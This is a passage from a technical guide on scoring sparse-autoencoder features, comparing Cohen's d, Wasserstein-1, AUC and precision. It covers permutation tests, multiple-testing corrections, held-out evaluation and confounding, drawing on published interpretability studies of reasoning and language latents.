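3. Count how many features the top k by |d| and the top k by standardized W1 have in common.
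4. Plot |d| on the horizontal axis and standardized W1 on the vertical axis.
5. Plot the CDFs of the features furthest above the diagonal, and read the texts on which the two groups differ most.

Papers often report the overlap in step 3 as a Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear on at least one list. Kong and colleagues used it to compare the top 1% of neurons under several measures of distribution shape. The index can look low even when the lists are similar. Two lists of 100 that share 50 features have an index of 0.33, because together they contain 150 different features. For comparison, two lists of 100 drawn at random from 16,384 latents share 0.6 latents on average.

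Every feature in the step 4 plot should be on or above the diagonal. A point clearly below it means the calculation is wrong, perhaps because the two scores used different texts or weights, or because someone passed histogram counts to SciPy as if they were activations.

Small differences in rank are not worth investigating. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen resampled their texts 500 times and recalculated their ranking each time. The 95% interval for rank was 1 to 2 for the top latent, but 3 to 22 for another latent they studied closely. If a latent like the second one ranks 5th by d and 15th by W1, the difference could easily be noise.

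The next table lists the patterns most likely to appear, including some that require AUC or firing rates as well.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw W1 is high, but d and standardized W1 are low | The feature has a large numerical scale, or one text has an extreme activation | Use standardized scores and read the most strongly activating texts |
| Standardized W1 is well above \|d\| | The groups differ in spread, the target has several clusters, or some comparison texts activate the feature more strongly | Plot the CDFs and read texts on both sides of the crossing |
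| Both scores are large, but the difference in means is negative | The target lowers the activation, or the feature responds with negative values | Check the feature's usual sign and look for a target that raises it |
| d and raw W1 favour different targets | The activations vary more on one target than on the other | Compare the two targets directly |
| d changes with the size of the target group | The two groups have unequal variances | Average the variances with equal weight |
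| d and standardized W1 are low, but AUC is high | An extreme activation inflates the standard deviation | Read that text and recalculate the scores with a cap |
| All three are low, but most firings are on the target | The latent responds to a narrow part of the target | Test a narrower target |
| d is infinite or undefined | The activations do not vary within either group | Report the two means and raw W1 |

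### Agreement among other rankings

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives the most detailed comparison of d with other scores, but does not include W1. It reports a rerun of its full set of tests on one layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct with one reasoning dataset, ranking latents once by AUC and once by frequency ratio. The frequency ratio is the share of reasoning texts on which a latent exceeds a threshold, divided by the share of other texts on which it does. Adding 0.01 to both shares keeps the ratio finite.

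The outcomes were similar. Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text raised the activation of 95 of the top 100 latents ranked by AUC and 96 of the top 100 ranked by frequency ratio. None of the remaining latents met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The paper also reports that the top 100 lists under d, AUC and frequency ratio overlap substantially.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every list included only latents with a d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a statistically significant difference. This filter can create overlap by itself. If 150 latents pass and two lists each contain 100 of them picked at random, the lists will share about 67. If 100 or fewer pass, the lists will be identical.

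The filter may have had this effect here. For a different model, Gemma-2-9B, on the same dataset, the results cover only 78 latents, presumably because no others passed the filter. In the test of alternative scores, the AUC list and the frequency-ratio list have the same average d (0.830) and the same average AUC (0.667), so they probably contain nearly the same latents. The experiment supports the paper's conclusion about latents that pass the filter, but it cannot show whether AUC or frequency ratio would have found good latents with a d below 0.3.

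Changing the texts had a much larger effect. For six combinations of model and layer, the paper compared the top 100 latents by d on two reasoning datasets. The two lists shared only 11 to 32 latents. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the latents chosen with one dataset were not chosen with the other. A researcher with limited time will probably learn more by repeating the ranking on a second dataset than by adding a second score on the first.

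### Frequency-weighted d

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* multiplies d by the share of all samples on which the feature is active. In the SAEs it studied, only the 64 largest latents are active at a time, so this share is how often the latent is among those 64.

The weight strongly favours common latents. In the earlier example, a rare latent fired on 10% of French texts and 0.1% of others, and a common latent fired on 90% of French texts and 50% of others. The common latent's d was about twice as high (0.97 against 0.46). If the two groups are the same size, the rare latent fires on about 5% of all texts and the common one on 70%, so their weighted scores are 0.02 and 0.68.

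The weight also counts firings on the comparison group. Suppose one latent fires on every French text and nothing else, with a d of 1.5, while another fires on every text in both groups, with a d of 1.0. Their weighted scores are 0.75 and 1.0, so the latent that always fires ranks higher. This could be useful in a search for features that affect many of a model's outputs, but it is less suitable for assigning a latent to a concept, because firing where the concept is absent can raise the latent's score. Weighting by the firing rate on the target group alone would avoid that.

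### Jensen–Shannon separability

Fereidouni and colleagues use a score that compares all the candidate targets at once. For k targets, they average the k activation distributions into a mixture M and calculate

√( [H(M) − average of H(f_i)] / log₂ k ),

where f_i is the distribution for target i and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is over its possible values. The score is 0 if all the distributions are the same and 1 if none of them overlap.

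Unlike raw W1, this score does not depend on units or on how far apart the activations are. In the five-value example, treating each distinct activation as its own category gives a score of 0.72, which stays the same if the highest activation changes from 6 to 60. But the score does depend on how the researcher bins the values, whereas W1 needs no bins. If 0 and 1 fall in the same histogram bin, the score drops to 0.63.

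Fereidouni and colleagues averaged the score over all the features in a layer of Gemma-2-2B. On a dataset of news articles in four categories, the average was 0.366 for the model's own coordinates, 0.650 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. The SAEs also had higher averages on the other four datasets. Part of this advantage could come from a rule that gives a feature the maximum score if all its activations belong to one target. A latent that fires on a single article would score 1 under this rule, but the model's coordinates would rarely benefit because they are almost never exactly zero.

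A high score also does not show which target the feature belongs to, or whether one target differs from the rest or they all differ from each other. The score is better for comparing layers or types of feature than for assigning individual features to targets, unless the researcher also calculates it for each pair of targets.

### W1 averaged over many features

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, used W1 as a check on another distance. They wanted to predict when a model's accuracy on a group, such as images from one type of scanner, depends on that group's share of the training data. They expected the share to matter most when the model already represents the groups differently. They measured this difference along each dimension of the model's last hidden layer and averaged the results. They compared only examples with the same correct label, so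 that differences in the groups' mix of labels would not affect the result.

Alloula and colleagues mainly used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two histograms. It tends to be too high in small samples, because random differences between the bars all add to the total. In a dataset of skin images whose smallest group had 60 samples, it exceeded 0.25 even for a random split. They therefore repeated the analysis with average W1 and the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariances. The three measures were correlated, and greater separation predicted greater sensitivity to the training data under all three.

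W1 was a more informative check on total variation than it is on d, because it does not need the histograms that made total variation unreliable. All three measures used the same representations, so their agreement cannot rule out a problem with the data. Average W1 also gives more weight to dimensions with large activations, and it measures the separation of a whole layer but does not identify the features responsible.

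### AUC or precision as the second score

AUC is often more useful alongside d than standardized W1 is, particularly when activations have long tails. It depends only on the order of the activations, so an extreme value cannot hide good separation by inflating a standard deviation. When projections are close to normal with equal spreads, AUC adds little because d almost determines it. AUC can also miss differences that W1 detects, such as a difference in spread between two groups with the same centre.

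A latent that fires on only a small part of the target scores poorly on both d and AUC, as the rare latent did. To know whether a firing reliably indicates French, a researcher needs a score based on precision, the share of firings that are on French.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses average precision to find neurons that respond to particular psychological concepts. For each neuron, it ranks sentences from highest to lowest activation and counts those with a given concept as correct and all others as incorrect. At each correct sentence, it calculates the fraction of sentences up to that point that are correct, and average precision is the mean of these fractions. Unlike d, average precision increases when a neuron has a few very reliable activations.

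Average precision depends on how common the target is, as the rare and common latents show.

| Score | Rare latent | Common latent |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Average precision, half of texts French | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Average precision, 1% of texts French | 0.059 | 0.017 |

The common latent has higher average precision when half the texts are French, but when only 1% are French, the rare latent's average precision is more than three times as high. Researchers should therefore calculate average precision on texts where the target is as frequent as in the intended use, or reweight the texts to match that frequency. If the frequency is unknown, the firing rates in the two groups are more useful, because readers can use them to calculate precision for any target frequency.

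## Ruling out chance

Two random samples of texts almost never produce identical activations, so both scores are usually above zero even for a feature with no link to the target. In a search through thousands of features, some will score high by chance.

### Scores on pure noise

If a feature's activations have the same distribution on French texts as on other texts, the true W1 is 0, but the W1 between two samples is still positive. W1 averages the absolute gaps between values of the same rank, so gaps where the French activation is higher do not cancel gaps where it is lower.

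The CDFs show how large this floor is. At an activation level where the true CDF is F, the difference between the two sample CDFs averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2F(1 − F)/n), where n is the number of texts in each group. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up over all activation levels gives

expected W1 ≈ 2/√(πn) × ∫ √(F(x)[1 − F(x)]) dx.

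For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the integral is about 1.61, so the expected W1 is about 1.82/√n. Cohen's d is also nonzero by chance. The difference between two sample means has a standard deviation of √(2/n), so |d| averages about 2/√(πn), or 1.13/√n.

| Texts per group | Expected W1, in standard deviations | Expected \|d\| | Expected largest \|d\| among 16,384 features |
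|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The approximation for W1 is slightly too high in small samples, and the exact figure for 50 texts is closer to 0.25. The floor also depends on the shape of the distribution. For a latent that takes only two values, standardized W1 equals |d|, so both have a floor of 1.13/√n.

When both groups are drawn from the same normal distribution, standardized W1 is on average 1.6 times |d|. With 50 texts per group, a feature unrelated to the target typically has a standardized W1 about 0.1 above its |d|, so a gap of that size is no reason to look for a difference in shape between the two groups' distributions.

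Adding comparison texts reduces the noise only up to a point. For groups of different sizes, 2/n becomes 1/n_T + 1/n_C. With 50 French texts and 5,000 others, the expected W1 is still 0.18, because most of the noise comes from the French sample.

### The best of many features

The last column of the table shows the effect of searching through 16,384 independent, normally distributed features that have no link to the target. With 50 texts per group, the highest |d| averages 0.87, which is "large" by Cohen's convention, and about 230 features have a |d| above 0.5. Standardized W1 is never below |d| for any feature, so its highest value is at least as large.

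Real features are correlated, so they give fewer independent chances for a high score, and the maximum score expected by chance tends to be lower than it would be if they were independent. Searching over several layers, targets or ways of combining tokens adds chances and tends to raise the maximum. For example, testing 16,000 latents against ten languages gives 160,000 chances for a lucky match.

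### Latents that rarely fire

The figures for normal features can be badly wrong for latents that fire on only a few texts. Suppose a researcher has 20 French texts and 1,000 others, and a latent fires on one French text and nothing else. The 1,000 zeros make the pooled standard deviation so small that d is 1.64, however strongly the latent fires on that text. A standard t-test, which also pools the variances, gives t = 7.3 and a p-value below one in a billion.

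If a latent fires on exactly one of the 1,020 texts, that text has a 2% chance of being French. Among 1,000 such latents, about 20 would therefore reach a d of 1.64 by chance. Welch's t-test, which keeps the two variances separate, gives t = 1.0 for these 20, which is not significant.

With groups of equal size, rare latents have a low d, but they can still look perfectly selective. If 50 of 100 texts are French, a latent that fires on four texts at random has a 6% chance of firing only on French ones. The search in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) first returned twelve "most selective" latents whose top tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for the planned intervention.

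Requiring a minimum number of firings removes most of these cases. The researcher should count firings across both groups, because a minimum for French texts alone would favor latents that happened to fire on French.

### A test that includes the search

A permutation test measures the effect of luck directly. It shuffles the group labels, which breaks any link between feature and target, and repeats the whole search. The full procedure is:

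1. Set aside some texts before calculating any scores.
2. On the remaining texts, calculate d and standardized W1 for every feature that fires often enough.
3. Shuffle the labels "French" and "other" among the texts, keeping the group sizes the same. Move whole texts, not tokens, because the text is the sampling unit. Use the same shuffle for every feature, so that the correlations between features are preserved.
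4. Recalculate both scores for every feature, and record the largest |d| and the largest standardized W1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times.
6. For each feature, count the shuffles in which the largest score was at least as high as the feature's real score. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is a p-value that already accounts for the search.
7. Keep the features with a p-value below 0.05, or below 0.025 if passing on either score is enough.
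8. Resample the texts to see how much the scores and ranks vary.
9. Recalculate the scores of the surviving features on the texts set aside in step 1, and report those values.

If the groups consist of matched pairs, such as sentences and their translations, the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this and repeats its selection procedure on every shuffled dataset. It requires at least eight distinct pairs for selection and eight for evaluation, and otherwise records the target as not testable. With eight pairs, there are only 256 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004.

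Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the maximum over features in their study of introspective answers. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference in means averaged 1.43, and 95% of the values lay between 0.60 and 3.34. The largest real difference was 31.55, far above the value from any shuffle.

However, they shuffled individual answers, 100 for each of 40 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the test overstates the amount of independent data. In the extreme case where all 100 answers to a prompt had the same activations, the shuffled maximum would be about ten times as high, averaging around 14. That is still well below 31.55 but above 11.87, the difference for their top-ranked latent. Shuffling whole prompts would show whether that difference is larger than expected by chance.

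### Corrections for multiple tests

Taking the maximum in step 4 already corrects for the number of features, but p-values calculated separately for each feature need a correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 16,384 features and 50 texts per group, a normally distributed feature needs a |d| of about 1.0 to pass. Holm's method gives the same protection against even one false positive but is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it a little for each larger one.

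The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the selected features, so it suits a search whose results will be tested further. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) combines it with permutation p-values for the separate components of a statistical model. Computing separate p-values takes many shuffles when there are many features. With N shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so passing a Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features takes about 328,000 shuffles, while a test based on the maximum score across features needs only a few hundred.

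Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, chose Holm's method because they planned to interpret by hand each latent that passed. They gave GPT-2 Small 300 prompts that it should complete with the name of the person receiving an object, then compared the 61 failures with the 239 successes. Of 24,576 latents, 146 passed, and the highest d was 2.93.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the share of false positives with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features. The copies keep the correlations between features but carry no additional information about the target, and a feature passes only if it scores higher than its copy by a wide enough margin. With a target of 10% false positives, 129 of 512 features from Pythia-70M passed on a set of 4,096 sentences labelled by sentiment. If the method works as intended, about 13 of those are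 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT language model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests removes this result, but a correction cannot detect every misleading result.

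A real difference between groups can have nothing to do with what the network learned. French and English, for example, use different tokens, which produce different activations even in a random network. A permutation test would correctly find that such a feature separates the groups. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. If the scores are just as high for that copy, training did not create the separation.

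### Significant differences in spread

The null hypothesis of a permutation test of W1 is that the two distributions are identical, so a significant result need not mean that French raises or lowers the activation. As shown earlier, a normally distributed projection with equal means but standard deviations of 1.5 on French texts and 1 on the others has a standardized W1 of 0.31. With 200 texts per group, noise alone would give a W1 of about 0.13, so the test would probably detect the difference. The feature may vary more on French texts simply because they cover more topics.

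Testing the difference in means also helps, but shuffling the group labels and recomputing d can mislead when the groups differ in both size and spread. For example, a feature might have the same mean in both groups but a standard deviation of 3 on 20 French texts and 1 on 1,000 others. Shuffling mixes the French values into both groups, so it greatly underestimates how much the mean of 20 French texts can vary. The difference would appear significant at the 5% level nearly half the time. Recomputing Welch's t after each shuffle, instead of d, largely avoids this problem, although 20 texts is still a small sample.

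### Bootstrap intervals and ranks

Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how precise a score is, which a permutation test does not show. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the existing texts, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. For a normally distributed feature with a d of 0.8, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 with 50 texts per group, and from about 0.6 to 1.0 with 200.

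Resampling intervals for W1 need more careful interpretation because W1 cannot be negative. When the groups do not differ, sampling noise already raises W1 above zero, and resampling adds more noise, making W1 about 40% higher in the resamples than in the original data. An interval for W1 that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of a difference. It is more useful to compare the observed W1 with its average under shuffled labels.

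The bootstrap is harder to justify for whole hidden states than for single features. Imaizumi, Ota and Hamaguchi (2019), in *Hypothesis Test and Confidence Analysis with Wasserstein Distance on General Dimension*, explain that statisticians knew the large-sample behavior of the Wasserstein distance for one-dimensional data but not for general data in several dimensions, and they develop an approximation for the multidimensional case. Label shuffling works in any number of dimensions because it requires only that the labels be interchangeable when the groups don't differ.

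The bootstrap can also show whether a feature stays near the top of a ranking. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's 500 resamples, all 12 of their main latents stayed in the top 50 every time. Among 16,384 independent noise features, by contrast, the one with the highest |d| would stay in the top 50 in only a little over half of the resamples, and the 12th in about a fifth. An inclusion rate of 50% is therefore no evidence of a link, even though it is far higher than the 0.3% expected for a feature picked at random.

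Resampling the same texts gives little information about how a feature would rank on new ones. Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated five sets of prompts with different random seeds, and the latent with a d of 2.93 ranked first in only one of them. The latents that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in the original set, with d values between 2.78 and 2.90. The differences between these values and 2.93 are small compared with the standard error of about 0.19. These results support the claim that this group of latents distinguishes failures from successes, but they don't establish that any one latent does it best.

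### Scores on held-out texts

The highest-scoring features in a sample tend to have scores inflated by chance, so their scores usually fall on new texts. In the example with 16,384 noise features, the top-scoring feature has a |d| of about 0.87 and a conventional 95% interval of 0.46 to 1.28, even though its true d is 0. On 50 new texts per group, its |d| would average 0.16.

Held-out texts remove this bias because they weren't used to choose the feature. They also make a modest effect easier to confirm. With 50 held-out texts per group and one feature chosen in advance, a |d| of 0.40 is significant at the 5% level, whereas a search over all 16,384 features requires about 1.0. Holding texts out leaves fewer for the search. All translations of a sentence have to go on the same side of the split, as do all passages from the same document.

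Cohen's d can also be large because the groups were chosen using the same values it compares. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* reports a d of 1.79 between the selection statistics of the latents that passed and those that did not, and describes the separation as large and meaningful, but the latents passed because their statistics were high. Comparing the top quarter of a single normal distribution with the rest gives a d of 2.5, even though there are no real groups.

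### A forum study with very large values of d

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports much higher scores than most studies. The latents it links to particular kinds of text have an average d of 5.11 in GPT-2 Small and 7.22 in Gemma 2 9B. The study used 688 short texts from 241 matched sets, each expressing roughly the same content in two or three forms, such as "8-3" and "Eight minus three". The texts cover 20 combinations of topic and form, with an average of about 34 texts per combination.

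To select latents for a group, the post counted the texts in the group with an activation of at least 5 and subtracted the number of such texts outside it, excluding other forms of the same topic. It then calculated d for the selected latents, apparently on the same texts, and reports no values of d for texts not used in the selection. Its permutation test instead checks whether texts on the same topic have similar activations overall.

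Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the strongest results. *A black box made less opaque part 2*, an earlier post in the series that used the same texts, reports a selection score of 33 for symbolic arithmetic in GPT-2 Small, so at least 33 texts in that group must have passed the threshold.

The unequal group sizes explain much of why the d values are so high. Suppose a latent has the same nonzero activation on 59% of the 34 target texts, and is zero on the other target texts and on all 585 comparison texts. Its d is about 5.1, the average for GPT-2 Small, even though it misses two in five target texts. If the two groups' variances had equal weight, d would be 1.7.

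A tiny spread within each group can also make d large. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a d of 16.5 between two sets of training runs that explained 0.828 and 0.846 of the variance in a model's activations. The difference is small in practical terms, but runs that differed only in their random seed varied even less.

The forum series also contains an informal held-out test. The first post, *A black box made less opaque part 1*, selected latents using a much smaller set of texts, with only about ten in some categories. When the second post applied those latents to new texts, their activations were low in most groups, except mainly those with distinctive symbols such as emojis and mathematical operators. The author concluded that most of the original latents had responded to the particular wording of the first texts.

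## Does the feature follow the concept or something that accompanies it?

A feature can pass a permutation test, keep its score on held-out texts, and still have no link to the target. If most of the French texts in a study are recipes and most of the others are news reports, a feature for recipes will separate the two groups. This problem is called confounding. The groups differ in a second property as well as the target, and the feature may respond to that property instead. A confounder can raise both Cohen's d and the Wasserstein-1 distance, so checking that the two measures agree can't detect it, and neither can collecting a larger sample in the same way.

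### A score that disappears within topics

Suppose a researcher has 100 French texts, 80 recipes and 20 news reports. The comparison group has 100 texts in other languages, 20 recipes and 80 news reports. Whatever the language, one latent has an activation of 9 or 11, equally often, on recipes and 1 or 3, equally often, on news reports.

| Texts compared | French mean | Other mean | Pooled standard deviation | Cohen's d | Standardized W1 |
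|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.37 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Recipes only | 10 | 10 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| News only | 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |

Over all the texts, d is well above Cohen's threshold for a "large" effect, the AUC is 0.80, and randomly shuffling the labels would almost never produce as large a gap, but within either topic the gap is zero. Statisticians call this kind of split stratification and each topic a stratum. A latent that responded only to French and had the same overall d would have that same d within each topic.

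Real strata rarely give a difference of exactly zero. With 20 texts on one side and 80 on the other, chance alone produces an average |d| of about 0.2. The pooled standard deviation also tends to shrink within strata, which can make a small remaining difference look important. If French raised the latent's activation by 0.5 within each topic, d within each topic would be about 0.5, although language would explain only a tenth of the overall gap. Reporting the raw differences too, and averaging them across strata, therefore helps. Averaging W1 works less well, because chance differences do not cancel. A permutation test can allow for topic by shuffling labels only within each stratum.

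Stratifying fails if every French text is a recipe and every other text is news, since no stratum then contains both groups. It also controls only for confounders that the researcher has thought of and can label.

### Confounders in published comparisons

One quick check is whether the groups can be told apart without the network. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring pieces of model-written reasoning. A simple classifier given only the words separated them with an AUC of about 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out text. The high-scoring texts were longer (a median of 1,211 words, against 453), and 99% of them contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section alone gave an AUC of 0.70.

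Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the groups differ mainly in whether the solution is complete. The evidence for that confounder is weaker than the evidence that the groups are badly matched. The figure of 0.70 was uncertain by 0.20 either way, and the word-based classifier still scored 0.83 after answer and formatting cues were removed. Subject matter or vocabulary may matter just as much. Whichever confounder is responsible, a latent that separates these groups could be responding to something much simpler than good reasoning.

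Individual words can also be confounders. A latent that responds to "bank" in either sense would score well for finance if only the finance texts contained the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) used d to measure how well neurons and latents distinguish the meanings of 407 words with at least two meanings, such as "bank". Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the latents active on these words blended the meanings. An SAE with four times as many latents did hardly any better.

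Ait Hou and Hwa report a GPT-2 latent for which d between a word's meanings is below 0.5 for 232 words, and they conclude that it encodes word form. But a low d shows only that the latent responds similarly to a word's different meanings. This latent fired on 47.5% of all inputs, so it may respond to something common in text that has little to do with those 232 words.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

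Reasoning text often contains phrases such as "wait", "therefore" and "let us consider". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, George Ma and colleagues tested whether latents chosen by d respond to reasoning or to phrases like these. They compared general web text with reasoning texts from two sources, a set of worked mathematics problems and a set of explained answers to general questions. They ran 22 configurations, 14 of them on the three main models, and kept up to 100 latents in each. Twenty of the 22 ranked latents by d.

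For each latent, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these, typically three tokens, into 500 web texts of 64 tokens each, and compared the activations with those on unaltered text. They tried eight ways of inserting them and kept the result with the largest effect.

In the main models, 45% to 90% of the latents in each configuration showed a significant rise with a d of at least 0.2, and 23% to 66% reached 0.8. Picking the best of eight methods exaggerates these figures only slightly, because with 500 texts per condition, fewer than 1% of unaffected latents should reach 0.2 by chance. Latents in two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, were less sensitive, with 43% to 56% reaching 0.2 and at most 8% reaching 0.8.

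These results show that a few words are often enough to activate a latent, but they don't show that it responds only to those words. Ma and colleagues report activation sizes for one layer of Gemma-3-12B, in the configuration where insertion affected the fewest latents among the main models. Inserting the words raised the mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, almost the 558.3 recorded on reasoning text, but a few latents with very large activations dominate that mean. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, about a third of the way to the 144.2 on reasoning text. Inserting randomly chosen tokens for comparison would show how much of the rise comes from the particular words and how much from disrupting the text.

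### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues ran another test on the latents that insertion did not activate. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess each latent's pattern from its top tokens and most activating texts. The model then wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning texts meant to leave it inactive. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if the latent's activation on it exceeded half of the latent's highest activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had found three counterexamples of each kind.

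In the main models, the researchers analysed 248 latents this way, with at most 20 from any configuration. None met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini reported high confidence in 236 of the verdicts. Another 117 latents from three other models also failed to meet the criteria.

Some of the counterexamples are persuasive. One latent in Gemma-3-4B was active on a model's plan for explaining image captioning, but also on directions for tourists crossing a jungle to reach a temple. Both texts state a purpose and then list steps with words such as "first" and "need". Another latent was active on text about solving the parts of a problem separately and on text about wrapping plates separately.

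Other counterexamples depend on a debatable definition of reasoning. In one original text, the writer thinks through recent developments in AI to answer a question. A paraphrase apparently based on it begins by simply stating that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature for deliberation ought to be inactive on it. One supposedly non-reasoning text starts, "To critique this novel effectively, I need to formulate a structured approach", which sounds a lot like planning. Gemini wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, so an independent human check of both would strengthen the result.

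### The argument that sparsity favors simple cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues. They write a model's internal state on reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is always present with strength a. The vector g is random noise spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. It represents all the ways texts that express the same reasoning can differ.

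They then assume an SAE whose directions, the columns of a matrix W, match these k directions exactly. Its latents z minimize

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the second term penalizes the total size of the latents. Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, each latent can be solved for separately. The solution moves every coordinate of h toward zero by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than that becomes exactly zero.

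The cue occupies one coordinate, so it survives whenever a is larger than λ/2. The noise has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1) in each direction, and with enough directions almost every coordinate falls below the cutoff. The theorem states that the average squared length the SAE keeps from the noise is at most

b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ is again the standard normal density.

For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the SAE keeps 56% of the cue's squared length. It keeps 42% of the noise's squared length if there are 4 other directions, but only 0.2% if there are 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest latents. With 10 latents and 1,000 noise directions, these SAEs keep at most about 17% of the noise.

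The argument leaves out how an SAE learns its directions and treats them as perpendicular, which real directions are not. Its most important assumption is that everything about reasoning apart from the cue behaves like noise. If reasoning texts also shared a stable direction for reasoning itself, the same calculation would preserve that direction as well as it preserves the cue. The theorem therefore supports the claim that sparsity favors whatever is simple and stable, but it assumes that reasoning is neither. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which provide the main evidence for their case.

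### Limits of the negative result

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents selected by comparing reasoning text with other text. They do not rule out latents that respond partly to cues and partly to reasoning. They also do not rule out that the model spreads information about reasoning over many latents or represents it nonlinearly.

Their definition of a genuine reasoning feature is also strict, as they acknowledge. The feature must respond far more to reasoning than to other text, ignore phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and remain stable when someone rewords the text without changing its logic. A thorough search for exceptions would probably disqualify many features that researchers find useful, such as the French neurons that also fire on French names. Finding 0 out of 248 is good evidence that none of these latents is a pure detector of reasoning, but it doesn't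 measure their error rate on ordinary text, where some could still be fairly accurate.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, defend the opposite reading. They present steering experiments and report that the reasoning features they found exist only in models with reasoning capabilities. That finding would also fit features for cue words, because training a model to reason at length also trains it to write "wait" and "let me check".

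Ma and colleagues also tested an SAE from Galichin's group. Inserted tokens activated 77% of its top latents on the mathematics texts and 59% on the general questions. The researchers examined 40 latents further, and none passed. However, Ma and colleagues chose latents by d, while Galichin's group looked for latents that were selectively active on a list of reasoning-related words, so the two groups may be disagreeing about different latents.

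### Changing one attribute at a time

Confounding is easiest to rule out when the groups of inputs differ only in the concept being tested. For grammar, researchers can use BLiMP, a public collection of minimally different sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a rule that the other follows. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies SAEs to these pairs.

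*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-editing model to create such pairs for images. One set has 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one annotated attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast. The other has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, with one kind of object missing from the second picture. The researchers matched latents to attributes on ordinary photographs, then measured how often the matched latents switched on when an edit added the attribute and off when an edit removed it.

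Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test. For trained SAEs, a good match on ordinary photographs did not guarantee a good response to edits. With one common type of SAE, the match to bird attributes improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger SAE has more latents to choose from, and presumably more that track an attribute only through its usual surroundings. Across the SAEs for everyday scenes, the correlation between match and response was about zero when an attribute could have several latents and negative when it could have only one. For birds, it was positive.

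One latent matched to "sports ball" may follow the tennis court rather than the ball. The four photographs that activated it most were all related to tennis, and at least one had no visible ball. Editing a photograph to remove the ball but keep the court would help show which one the latent follows.

Klotz and colleagues also checked attributes that the edits should not have changed. The latents matched to these attributes still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, and random switches in opposite directions cancel out in their main score, but a single pair is still weak evidence. Faulty edits probably cause some of the switching, since annotators rejected 10.7% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

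Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used a cleaner edit for text. Serbian has two alphabets, and software can convert text from one to the other without changing a word. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B and used the Jaccard index to compare the sets of latents active on the final token.

| What differs between the two versions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
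| Alphabet | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

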